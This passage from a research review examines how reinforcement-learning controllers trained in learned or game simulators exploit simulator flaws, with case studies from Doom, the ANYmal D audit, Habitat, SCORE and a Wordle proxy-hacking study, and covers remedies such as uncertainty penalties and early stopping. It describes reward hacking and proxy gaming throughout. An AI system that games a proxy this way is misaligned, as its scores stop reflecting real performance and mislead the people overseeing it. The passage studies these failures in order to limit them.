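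At τ = 1, the simulator produced fireballs and the controller learned to dodge them, but it still survived 277 fewer steps in the real game than in the simulator. Raising τ further, which added randomness, helped for two reasons. First, it made tricks such as extinguishing fireballs unreliable, because they work only if the simulator reacts to the same movement in the same way each time. Second, it made the simulated game harder than the real one, with erratic fireballs and some deaths without any visible cause. A controller that coped with these conditions found the real game easier, which is why the one trained at τ = 1.15 scored 918 in the simulator but 1,092 in the real game. At τ = 1.3, the simulated game was too difficult for the controller to learn much, although its results varied less from run to run.

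The simulated score can't be used to choose the temperature τ, because it is highest where the controller performs worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber treat τ as a setting to tune, and finding its best value requires scores from the real game. Tuning τ this way uses outcome feedback, even if it changes only one number. The best value is also less certain than it appears from the table, because the ± figures measure variation between games, not between repeated training runs.

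Random play was enough to build a simulator of one room. In a more complicated world, a player has to acquire some skill before it can even reach most places, so random recordings would never cover them. For such tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed an iterative procedure:

1. Start with an untrained simulator and an untrained controller.
2. Run the controller in the real environment and record what happens.
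3. Train the simulator on the recordings, and train the controller inside the simulator.
4. Return to step 2 if the controller cannot yet do the task.

They also suggested rewarding the controller for visiting places that the simulator predicts badly, so that the next recordings would cover them. In their experiments, one round of recording and training was enough.

### Recordings without a fall

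In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested a more recent system of the same kind, the Robotic World Model. This neural network predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in steps of a fiftieth of a second. Its developers train walking policies on two seconds of predicted motion (100 steps) at a time. They released one trained model and a 200-second recording of the robot trotting in simulation, in which it never falls.

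Singh rebuilt the network, trained new versions of it on the recording, and used the developers' code to train policies inside those networks. He then tested the policies in a physics simulator he had built by hand for this robot. This simulator stood in for reality throughout the audit, and no policy ran on hardware. The developers' own finished policy fell in only 1 of 80 runs, so it was at least possible to pass the test.

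Policies from three rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 runs. Their simulated returns were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, while a policy from the released model had a simulated return of 2.07 and fell in 10% of its runs. The returns are not strictly comparable, because they come from different simulators and only the released model deducts a penalty for uncertainty. Still, a designer who had only these returns would have had no warning of the falls.

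One part of the network predicts whether a run ends in a fall, but the recording contained no falls for it to learn from. Policies that always fell in the physics simulator fell in at most 0.2% of 512 runs in the rebuilt simulators. When Singh gave these simulators the true motion leading up to real falls, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The policies' simulated states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recording than those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released model.

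Failing to predict falls cannot be the whole explanation, because the released model also missed all eight such falls of its own policy, and that policy still walked most of the time. The amount of data may also matter. The rebuilt simulators learned from 0.13% of the 6 million transitions the developers report using, so their failure is weak evidence about the published method at full scale.

Singh therefore generated 6 million transitions in the physics simulator, including noisy and random motion, and trained new simulators on them. The policies failed in a different way. Over 2,000 updates, simulated runs shrank from 228 steps to 1 because the penalty for uncertainty outweighed any reward for walking, so a policy scored best by ending the run at once. Singh attributes part of this failure to his own design mistakes in scaling the data wrongly and training too little.

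### Better prediction without better walking

The audit's most useful experiment started from the released model, which did produce walking policies. Singh trained it a little further on data from the physics simulator and saved 18 versions along the way. He then trained two or three policies in each version and measured how well they walked.

This required a new measure of success. In an earlier round, he had scored policies by the training reward, computed in the physics simulator. The two most damaged simulators in that round produced policies that stood still and ignored every command. Those policies still ranked third and fourth out of nine because they never fell. The new walking score measures how closely the robot follows its commanded speed, and drops to zero if the robot falls. The developers' policy scores 0.942, and standing still scores 0.069. A simulator counted as failed if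 most of its policies scored below 0.15.

All 18 versions predicted the robot's motion in the physics simulator better than the released model did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. The three with the lowest one-step error were all among the failures. At the original learning rate, 20 small training updates were enough to stop the model from producing walking policies.

This is evidence against judging simulators by short-range accuracy, and it is weaker evidence about accuracy in general. Only 2 of the 18 versions improved on the released model at 100 steps, the length that policy training uses. Singh had fixed in advance a test of whether error at 100 steps predicts walking, and the result was inconclusive. The rank correlation was +0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to +0.65. (A rank correlation is +1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one reverses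 the other.)

In another part of the audit, Singh compared two ways of training the simulator. In one, it always predicts the next step from the true previous state. In the other, it predicts eight steps in a row from its own output. The first method gave 10% less error one step ahead but five times as much after 368 steps, so the usual one-step test would have led to choosing the worse simulator. The first method never trained the simulator on its own inaccurate predictions, and its errors compounded in use, as described in the last section.

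A different check ranked the simulators well. Singh ran the developers' finished policy in each simulator and recorded how well it followed its commands. These results had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the walking score. But this was a secondary result, and the check may only measure how much a simulator differs from the original model. It also requires a trusted policy, which a team building its first simulator doesn't have.

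### An uncertainty estimate on the wrong scale

The penalty for uncertainty is supposed to keep policies away from states where the simulator's predictions are unreliable. The released model makes five predictions at each step and uses the spread between them to estimate its own error. Singh found that this estimate ranks errors well. At 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was +0.90.

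The estimated uncertainty was far too small, however. If it were correct, about 68% of outcomes would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. At 100 steps, only 4.6% did. Singh measured this on the released model with the released recording, which the model may have seen in training, so the estimate could be even further off on new data.

The penalty is too small by a factor that grows along the run. To cover 68% of outcomes, the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step and 31 times larger at 100 steps. A designer could correct a constant factor by giving the penalty a larger weight, but no single weight corrects both of these, so errors late in a run are penalised too little compared with errors at the start.

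The five predictions agree too much partly because they come from one shared network, with separate parts only at the end. The released code also averages the five after every step and continues from the average, which removes the differences that would otherwise build up. When Singh let each prediction continue from its own output, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

The audit as a whole rests on limited evidence. Singh worked alone, with AI assistance and mostly on a 2017 laptop, and no independent group has reproduced his results. The results cover only one robot with one gait on flat ground. Training was short, and even the best policies in the nine-simulator round fell in 31% to 45% of their runs. Every simulator that produced a walking policy was derived from the one released model. However, Singh fixed many of the decision rules before collecting the data, and he lists nine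 of his own claims that he later withdrew.

### Sliding along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues used a real robot to test whether a controller that beats another in simulation also beats it in reality. Their simulator, Habitat, contains scanned buildings. A wheeled robot has to navigate unfamiliar rooms and stop within 20 centimetres of a point specified only by its distance and direction.

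Researchers trained nine controllers for 500 million simulated steps each, with different sensors and simulator settings. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three layouts, scanned each layout, and ran the same routes in the room and in its digital copy. They did 405 runs in the room, which took about 40 hours, and 405 in the digital copy.

Under the settings of a 2019 public competition, eight of the nine controllers succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the two rise exactly in line. It was this low partly because nearly all the simulated scores were at the ceiling, so they differed too little to separate the controllers. A second score, which also takes into account how direct the route was, had a correlation of 0.60, but it still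 ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of controllers in the wrong order.

Much of the discrepancy came from how the simulator handled collisions. In Habitat, as in many game engines, a body that hits a wall slides along it, which makes movement smooth for human players. The simulator also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish. A controller could therefore push into a wall, slide round an obstacle, and get credit for a path straight through the obstacle. This did not work on the real robot, which stops when its bumper touches something.

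Two of the nine controllers, both of which estimate distances from an ordinary camera image, illustrate the effect. The numbers are route scores, with a maximum of 1:

| Controller trained with | Simulated room, sliding on | Simulated room, sliding off | Real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on, no motor noise | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Sliding off, full motor noise | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

With sliding on, the first controller scored higher than the second in the simulator but lower in the real room. This was a value inversion on a physical robot, and switching sliding off removed it. Across all nine controllers, switching it off raised the correlation between simulated and real results from 0.18 to 0.84 for success and from 0.60 to 0.88 for the route score. The number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five.

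Kadian and colleagues chose these settings by trying 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise and keeping the one that best matched the real results. Picking the best of 22 using only nine controllers probably overstates the final correlations, as in the optimizer's curse. The main finding is more reliable, because the chosen combination differs from the competition's settings only in whether sliding is turned on, and the researchers could see the mechanism in action. They learned the extent of the problem from real runs and changed the simulator by hand, so this is also a case of outcome feedback.

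Kadian and colleagues' results do not show that training with sliding made the controllers worse, although they write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. The three controllers trained with sliding had an average real route score of 0.61. Of those trained without sliding, the three with full motor noise also averaged 0.61, and the three with half the noise averaged 0.48. Noise and sliding changed together in these experiments, so the effect of sliding alone remains unknown. The sliding flaw clearly made the simulator less useful for choosing between controllers.

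The experiments in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) had sliding turned off from the start because of this result. *Out of the Box* (2021) reports that, on a real robot, controllers trained with Habitat's default settings tended to get stuck when they tried to slide along walls. It also reports that simulation-trained controllers could work in real rooms they had never seen.

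### When the real test passes

A real test can reveal a simulator's errors, but not drawbacks that nobody measures. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes two cases with physical equipment that show this.

The first is a controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. A team used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to operate the coils. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists working on the reactor had thought impossible, but it did so by using coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again because they feared it would break the reactor. The team then successfully trained the controller again without access to those coils.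 The original controller had succeeded on the real reactor as measured by its reward, which did not include strain. A more accurate model of the plasma would not have corrected that omission.

The second case used no simulator. Bird and Layzell let an evolutionary search configure a physical circuit meant to produce a steady wave at 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score without producing such a wave. It had become a radio receiver, and it amplified signals from nearby computers that looked steady during each two-millisecond measurement. The search learned from real measurements throughout, but it was still optimising a proxy.

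### What the cases share and how they were selected

The simulators for the game, the walking robot and the wheeled robot each left out a way of failing. In simulation, the game's monsters did not fire, the walking robot hardly ever fell, and walls did not stop the wheeled robot. Such omissions are easy to make, because recordings of a competent robot contain few falls and game engines make collisions smooth on purpose. These omissions are particularly harmful to a search, because the failure is no longer penalised and may be rewarded.

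The three studies are good evidence that a high simulated score can accompany poor real performance, but only indirect evidence that more optimisation makes a working controller worse. They compare finished controllers, or controllers from different simulators, and none directly shows real performance rising and then falling as training continues, as it did in the speed example. The closest case is Singh's simulator with 6 million transitions, where the walking score fell from 0.017 to 0.000 during training, but 0.017 is already worse than standing still.

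They are also weak evidence of how common such failures are. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes because they were surprising, and there is no count of the projects in which nothing unusual happened. Kadian and colleagues cite drones and legged robots that worked after training in simulation, and the next section discusses such cases. Published successes may be selectively reported too, since a team whose controller fails on the robot can repair the simulator and report only the version that worked. Estimating how much performance is lost by training in simulation requires comparing simulation-trained controllers with others on the same real task, as researchers have done for advertising auctions and video streaming (see "Learning from deployment itself").

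## Limiting the damage without real outcomes

A designer who cannot collect real outcomes can still change what the search optimises. The designer can deduct points where the simulator's predictions are uncertain, vary the simulator's physics, stop the search early, or confine it to behaviour that real data cover. The designer can also check the finished policy against records of an older one, but none of these methods feeds the new policy's real outcomes back into training.

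### A penalty for uncertainty

Engineers can fit several simulators to the same data, each from a different random starting point. The members of such an ensemble tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where data are scarce. A pessimistic search treats disagreement as a warning and maximises

J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λ · U(π),

where U(π) is the total uncertainty along the policy's simulated run and λ is a weight that the designer chooses.

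Take the machine with one speed setting again. Suppose three teams estimate its wear coefficient at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, while the real value is 1. Their average prediction is the same 10u − 0.4u² as before, and the highest and lowest predictions differ by 0.2u². With λ = 1, the penalty reverses the choice between two speeds:

| Speed u | Average simulated return | Disagreement | Penalised return | Real return |
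|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 35 | 25 |
| 12.5 | 62.5 | 31.25 | 31.25 | −31.25 |

A search over all speeds would now end at 8.3, where the real return is 13.9. With λ = 3 it would end at exactly 5, the best speed, and with λ = 10 at 2.1, where the real return is 16.5. The best weight is 3 because the simulators' average error is three times their disagreement, but the teams cannot know this ratio without running the machine at high speed. If all three teams had made the same mistake and got 0.4, their simulators would agree, and no value of λ would help.

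Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, introduced this kind of pessimism for policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts λ·u(s, a) from the reward at every step, where u(s, a) is the uncertainty about what follows action a in state s. MOReL ends the simulated run once uncertainty passes a threshold. MOPO's gradual deduction lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states if the reward outweighs the deductions.

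MOPO comes with a guarantee. Suppose u is at least as large as the simulator's real one-step error in every state, and λ is large enough to convert that error into lost return. The simulator's error for any policy π is then at most λU(π), so the penalised return never exceeds the real one. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return. For every other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

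The factor of 2 appears because the simulator may underrate π by λU(π), and the penalty then deducts the same amount again. Without a penalty, the loss from optimising in the wrong simulator depended on its errors for both the best policy and the selected one. With the penalty, the loss depends only on the uncertainty about the better policy π, so a policy can no longer be selected just because the simulator badly overrates it. The selected policy should also be at least roughly as good as the one that produced the recordings, since the simulator is accurate for that policy.

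Nobody knows how to compute a u that satisfies the condition. Yu, Thomas and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any member of the ensemble predicts for the next state. They say this has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave the user to choose λ. The standard deviation measures how variable each member expects the next state to be, not how much the members disagree. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another early penalty that measures disagreement as the largest difference between any two members' predictions.

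The heuristic worked fairly well in tests on recordings of simulated robots, with a physics simulator used in place of the real world. Yu, Thomas and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, an earlier method without a penalty, and MOPO scored higher on 11 of 12 standard data sets. In a separate task, a four-legged "ant" had to run at a 30-degree angle, although the recordings showed it running straight ahead. Under the new reward, the recorded runs scored 867 on average and 2,312 at best. MBPO's policy scored 14, and MOPO's scored 2,531.

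MBPO normally alternates between training the simulator and training the policy. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that MOPO amounts to a single round of this process. MOPO therefore has to rely on the penalty in place of the corrections that later rounds would bring.

Caution can reduce performance, as it did on the one data set where MOPO did worse. Half of the recordings in that data set came from an expert policy for a one-legged hopping robot. On a scale where an expert scores 100, simple imitation of the recordings scored 112, MBPO 56 and MOPO 24. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when its data include examples of it.

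The uncertainty estimate is also hardest to trust away from the recordings, where the search most needs it. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that neural networks' uncertainty estimates are hard to get right even on familiar data. The ANYmal D simulator in the last section, for example, ranked its errors well but underestimated them by a factor that grew along the run. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids committing to one λ by training a set of policies that range from optimistic to pessimistic, then selecting among them once the controller can interact with the real system. This works, but the selection depends on feedback from real outcomes.

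### Randomising the simulator's physics

Designers can also change the simulator from run to run, which roboticists call domain randomisation. The search then maximises the average return over many versions of the physics. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand this way in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, varying the size, mass, friction and starting position of objects and sometimes pushing or moving an object mid-run.

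Randomisation works against tricks that depend on one exact value. A grip that holds only at a certain friction fails in most versions of the simulation, so its average score is low. A higher temperature spoiled the trick of extinguishing fireballs in Doom in much the same way. A policy that can sense its surroundings may also learn to adjust to different conditions.

It does not protect against errors outside the chosen range. If the speed machine's designers draw the wear coefficient evenly from 0.3 to 0.5, the average return is still 10u − 0.4u², and the search still ends at a speed of 12.5. A range from 0.2 to 1.2 includes the real value of 1 and gives a speed of 7.1, with a real return of 20.4. Optimising for the worst case in that range does better, with a speed of 4.2 and a real return of 24.3. But if the range extends to 3, the same worst-case search ends at a speed of 1.7 and a real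 return of 13.9. The designers need to know roughly how wrong they could be to choose a good range.

Varying a simulator's parameters cannot cover some of its errors. Yu, Huey and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to reach a lightbulb. In reality a barrier blocks the direct path, but the simulator omits it. Varying mass or friction will not add the barrier, so the search learns to take the direct path.

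A wide range can also make the simulated task much harder than the real one. Yu, Huey and colleagues started with eight policies, each trained to imitate people on a different task. On average, the policies succeeded in 1.8% of randomised simulated runs and 37.8% of real ones, so a low score in such a simulator is a poor predictor of real performance.

### Stopping before the top

In the speed example, real return was close to its maximum after two steps of the search. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues work out when to stop if the reward is wrong but the simulator's dynamics are right.

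They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. This gives one number for each state-action pair, so a policy is a point in a space with one dimension per pair. The return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its pair. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and the return measures how far the point lies in that direction. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces.

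Let θ be the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. A search that starts inside the solid first moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return if θ is below 90°. Eventually the search reaches a face and has to move along it in a direction that still raises the proxy. If this new direction makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, its angle with the true reward's direction can be as large as θ + φ. Once θ + φ exceeds 90°, the true return may be falling.

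The designer does not know the true reward but can measure φ, because cos φ is the proxy return gained per unit of distance, as a fraction of what a straight path would gain. The condition θ + φ > 90° is the same as cos φ < sin θ, which gives the stopping rule:

stop when (proxy return gained in the next step) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction. With θ = 10°, the search can continue until its gains fall to 17% of this rate. With θ = 30° it has to stop at 50%, and with θ = 60° at 87%. Under the idealised search that Karwowski and colleagues analyse, every new face bends the path further away from the proxy's direction, so the danger grows as optimisation continues.

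If θ is an upper bound on the angle, the true return cannot fall before the search stops. When gains per unit of distance decline steadily, the search also stops at the policy on its path with the highest worst-case return over all true rewards within the angle θ. If the gains do not decline steadily, the search may stop at a worse policy, but the true return still does not fall. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

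Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as grids and randomly generated systems, with pairs of true and proxy rewards. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but using it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The loss is this large because the search stops as soon as any one possible true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising.

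Less reward was lost when θ was smaller. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from an expensive but trustworthy evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgement. They also found that the true reward fell less when policies were optimised mainly for the next few rewards, which is consistent with the safe horizon for simulators with wrong dynamics.

The rule does not carry over directly to wrong dynamics, because the simulator then misrepresents how often a policy reaches each state. The solid has the wrong shape, so there is no single angle to bound. In the speed example, the simulated slope falls from 10 at u = 0 to 6 at u = 5, so a designer would get the best real return by stopping when the slope fell to 60% of its initial value. If the real wear coefficient were 0.8 instead of 1, the right stopping point would be 50%, even though the simulated slopes would be the same.

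### Staying near real data

Two robotics projects from 2026 report that training policies in simulation improved their performance on real robots, even though the training included no real trials of the improved policies. Both projects started from a large amount of real data.

Yu, Huey and colleagues used a robot arm and a multi-fingered hand for eight tasks, such as lifting a cup, screwing in a lightbulb and pushing a ball into a small goal. People operated the robot remotely to record 890 demonstrations, 90 to 170 per task, and a separate neural network for each task, called the base policy, learned to imitate them. The base policy transforms a set of random numbers step by step into a movement. Different random numbers give different movements, all similar to something in the demonstrations.

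Their method, SCORE, leaves the base policy unchanged. A second network learns in simulation which numbers to supply in place of the random ones, and is rewarded for completing the task. Whatever it supplies, the base policy could have produced the resulting movement anyway. This is called a "support constraint" because, in statistics, the set of outcomes a process can produce is its support. The full version also adds a small correction to each movement.

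Yu, Huey and colleagues compared SCORE with other ways of improving the policy in simulation. The figures are averages over the eight tasks:

| Training in simulation | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Unconstrained | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections only | 68.3% | 59.5% |
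| Choice of starting numbers only | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| Starting numbers and small corrections (SCORE) | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The second row is more direct evidence than anything in the last section that optimising in a simulator can make a working controller worse. Unconstrained training raised the base policies' average success in simulation from 1.8% to 61.8% but halved it on the real robot. In the bottle-lifting task, success rose from 0% to 84% in simulation but fell from 22 of 24 runs to 12 on the robot. In the ball-pushing task, the policy learned to hit the table hard and trap the ball, which worked only with the simulator's contact physics. The averages somewhat overstate the problem, since unconstrained training also failed in simulation on two of the eight tasks.

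The constraint in the third row penalises a policy for differing from the demonstrations on average. It is looser than a support constraint because it does not forbid any particular movement, but it is tighter in another respect. If people used a slow grip in nine of ten demonstrations and a fast one in the tenth, the penalty discourages always using the fast grip, which a support constraint permits. In the task of pinching and lifting a cube, a weak penalty led to a dangerous strategy and a strong one preserved the base policy's mistakes. The best of five strengths achieved 60% on the robot, compared with 100% for SCORE, and finding that strength required real runs. This method also trained a separate network and then copied its behaviour, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

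The real demonstrations determined how much SCORE could improve a policy. For the cube task, Yu, Huey and colleagues trained one base policy on 110 good demonstrations. They trained a second after replacing 40 of these with recordings in which the operator missed or dropped the cube and tried again. The two base policies performed equally well, but SCORE reached 40% with the first and 100% with the second. SCORE could also train a bottle-grasping policy to pick up a carrot, because that policy sometimes pinched the neck of a bottle. It could not do the same with a cup-grasping policy, which never pinched anything.

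The team that developed SCORE tested each method with 8 to 24 real runs per task. The difference between 38% and 90% is too large to be chance, but the figures for individual tasks are rough. The supporting theory assumes that the simulator correctly ranks all policies that can run on the real robot. This probably holds only approximately, because value inversions are hard to rule out. A support constraint keeps the search away from movements without real precedent, but it does not correct the simulator's errors on familiar movements.

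*XPACE* (2026), by the World Model Team of XPENG Robotics, uses simulation even more cautiously. Its simulator is a neural network that predicts video of a humanoid robot from a given sequence of movements. The team used it to create examples of recovering from small mistakes, which are rare in good demonstrations:

1. Choose a moment in a real recording of a successful task.
2. Write a short detour in which one arm drifts away from its path for 8 or 16 frames and then returns.
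3. Have the simulator produce video of the detour only. The footage before and after it is real.
4. Discard the clip unless the arm's return brings the picture close to the real frame where the detour began.
5. Train the policy to imitate the clip from the furthest point of the detour onwards.

These clips made up 8% of the data in the final training stage. The team reports that including them further improved task completion on the real robot.

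In this procedure, people specify the movements and the policy imitates them. Policies are not selected for a high simulated return, so there is no pressure to find the simulator's mistakes. The procedure also simulates at most 32 consecutive frames, which limits how far errors can build up. However, it can only teach recoveries that people have specified.

XPACE used far more real data than SCORE. Its training drew on 5,000 hours of video of people and robots, including demonstrations by remotely operated robots. The team also trained the simulator on a separate set of failed attempts, because a simulator trained only on successes may predict success even for wrong movements. The ANYmal D simulators trained on a recording without falls had a similar flaw. If earlier policies produced some of XPACE's failed attempts, its simulator had already received outcome feedback.

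Together, the projects are the best evidence that a policy can improve in simulation without feedback from real outcomes on the improved version. They do not show that simulation alone is enough, because the real recordings had already established which movements work.

### Checking a policy against old logs

Companies and laboratories often have logs of what an older policy did and what happened. Off-policy evaluation uses such logs to estimate how a new policy would perform without running it. The logged outcomes are real, but they come from running the old policy.

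The standard method, importance sampling, estimates a new policy's average reward from runs logged under the old policy. It weights each run's reward by how likely the new policy would be to produce that run, relative to the old one, and then averages the weighted rewards. If the old policy chose an action 10% of the time and the new one would choose it 50% of the time, a run with that action gets a weight of 5. For a run with several actions, the weights multiply. The method doesn't use a simulator, so simulator errors can't affect the estimate.

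The problem is that a few runs can end up with almost all the weight. The effective sample size measures this as a share of the log. It is 100% if all runs have equal weight and close to zero if one run has almost all of it.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an exploratory study posted on the forum LessWrong, measured how this affects policies that exploit a flawed score. In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden word and sees which letters are in the right place (green) and which belong elsewhere (yellow). The study used a small language model and 156 possible words. The proxy score gave too much credit for yellow letters, while the true score rewarded solving the puzzle quickly.

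The author logged 2,000 games by a normal policy, which made a random guess 15% of the time so that every word had some chance of appearing. He or she then estimated other policies' proxy scores from these logs and compared them with scores from actual play:

| New policy | Actual proxy score | Estimate from logs | Effective share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training, different settings | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397 | 64% |
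| Worse player | 0.355 | 0.365 | 12% |
| Better player | 0.492 | 0.492 | 3% |
| Mild exploiter of the proxy | 0.443 | 0.321 | about 0% |
| Strong exploiter | 0.525 | 0.525 | about 0% |
| Exploiter that also solves more puzzles | 0.524 | 0.507 | about 0% |

The first two estimates are within about 0.01 of the actual scores. The other four fell below the 5% share that the author had set in advance as the minimum for a reliable estimate. Some are still close, but nobody could have known this from the logs. For the strong exploiter, two other versions of importance sampling gave 0.25 and 0.61 from the same 2,000 games.

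The exploiters often chose words that the normal policy almost never played. Random guessing gives each such word a probability of about 0.1%, so a game with two of them at two given turns occurs about once in a million games. A log of 2,000 games will almost certainly not include one, so it can't be used to estimate how such a game would go. The better player mostly chose words to which the normal policy also gave a reasonable probability, but its own probabilities were different enough that its effective share was low too. A low share therefore indicates only that the new policy acts too differently from the normal one for the logs to be useful, not that it is an exploiter.

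The study estimated the proxy score, so even a perfect estimate would have been misleading. The last policy in the table had a higher proxy score than the normal policy (0.524 against 0.396) and solved more puzzles (64.5% against 58%), but its true score was lower (0.207 against 0.256) because it took longer on some puzzles.

The study used one small model and one random seed for each evaluation. The exploiters were also artificial. The model was trained to imitate a scripted exploiter after seven attempts to produce one by training on flawed proxies had failed. Several of those attempts made the model better at Wordle, so optimising a flawed proxy does not always lead to exploitation. But the reason importance sampling failed does not depend on the game.

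Logs are still useful for rejecting bad candidates that differ only slightly from the current policy, such as the worse player in the table. The study cites work at the advertising company Criteo that uses off-policy evaluation to filter candidates before live tests. But a search in a simulator is meant to find policies that act differently from the current one, and the more they differ, the less useful the logs are for evaluating them.

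### The missing bound

Every remedy in this section requires a limit on how wrong the simulator can be, which the simulator itself cannot provide. For example, two workshops could use the same simulator for the speed machine, with a wear coefficient of 0.4. That coefficient is correct in the first workshop, where the best speed is 12.5. In the second, the real coefficient is 1 and the best speed is 5. A method that relies only on the simulator must choose the same speed for both. If it chooses 12.5, the second workshop's return is −31.25. If it chooses 5, the first workshop's return is 40 instead of 62.5.

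A more cautious algorithm does not help, since it only moves the loss from one workshop to another. A designer who sets λ, a range of friction values or the angle θ is judging which workshop is the real one. In the robot projects, demonstrations provided much of the information needed for that judgement, but only for movements similar to those people had recorded. For other movements, somebody has to run the new policy and record what happens.

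## Correcting the simulator from real outcomes

Once a new policy has run in the real system, the record of what happened can correct the simulator. Engineers refit the simulator to the enlarged record, improve the policy in it, and run the result again. This closes the learning loop from the first section:

```
repeat:
    deploy(policy)                        # the real system
    records = records + what happened     # real outcomes enter here
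    simulator = fit(records)
    policy = improve(policy, simulator)
```

Most trials still take place in the simulator. The real runs only have to keep it accurate in the states that the current policy reaches.

Richard Sutton introduced an early version, Dyna, in 1990. A Dyna program uses each real step both to improve its policy and to update a model of the world. Between real steps, it takes situations it has already met, uses the model to predict the result of one action, and learns from the prediction as if it were a real step. Every simulated run starts from a real situation and lasts one step, so errors don't build up from one simulated step to the next.

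### Collecting data in rounds

Engineers could instead collect real data once, before any training, and fit the simulator as well as they can. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show what this can cost. Let π̂ be the policy that scores best in the simulator and π′ any other policy. Then

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ ½ · [C(π̂) + C(π′)] · H · ε.

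ε is the simulator's average one-step error on the data. H is the factor that converts such errors into lost return, and it grows with the square of the horizon. C(π), the ratio from Jiang's bound, is the largest factor by which π reaches any state-action pair more often than that pair occurs in the data.

The term C(π′) is unavoidable, since no method can compete with a policy that mostly visits states and actions for which there are no data. Collecting data only once also makes C(π̂) a problem, because π̂ is not yet known and the search for it tends to make C(π̂) large by exploiting the simulator's errors where data are scarce. Even if the data are spread evenly over all states and actions, C can be as large as the number of state-action combinations. A robot arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million states before actions are counted.

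Ross and Bagnell therefore collect data in rounds. In each round, half of the new data comes from running the latest policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as human demonstrations. They add the new data to all the earlier data, refit the simulator and train the next policy. A state that takes up 10% of the latest policy's time makes up at least 5% of that round's data, so C for this policy is at most 2.

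The guarantee requires a "no-regret" fitting method, one whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single simulator chosen in hindsight. If that error is small, the simulator was accurate, on average, for the policies it produced. The exploration half of the data keeps the simulator accurate for good policies unlike the current one. Without it, the controller might never try a policy that the simulator underrates, so no data would correct the mistake.

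The method does not require a simulator that can represent the real system exactly, but the possible loss grows with the error of the best simulator available. Ross and Bagnell, who tested the method on a simulated helicopter, present it as a formal version of control engineers' existing practice of testing a controller and, if it performs badly, collecting more data where the model needs them.

### Short simulated runs

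Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combined repeated refitting with short simulated runs. Their method, MBPO, is the one that MOPO modifies (see the previous section). It uses an ensemble of neural networks to simulate k steps from a state in the real record, whereas Dyna simulates one. MBPO typically updates the policy 20 to 40 times for each real step, which is usually too many for methods without a simulator to remain stable.

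Janner and colleagues first looked for a guarantee of the form J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − C. If a new policy's simulated return exceeds the old policy's real return by more than C, then real return must rise. For full-length simulated runs, with rewards of at most 1 and an effective horizon of h steps, they obtain

C = 2h(h − 1)(ε_m + 2ε_π) + 4hε_π.

Here C is a loss of return, unlike Ross and Bagnell's C, which is a ratio. The simulator's error on the latest data is ε_m, and ε_π limits how far the new policy's action probabilities can differ from those of the policy that collected the data. If both are 0.01 and the horizon is 10, C is 5.8 and the largest possible return is 10. With a horizon of 100, the guarantee is useless because C is 598 and the largest possible return is 100.

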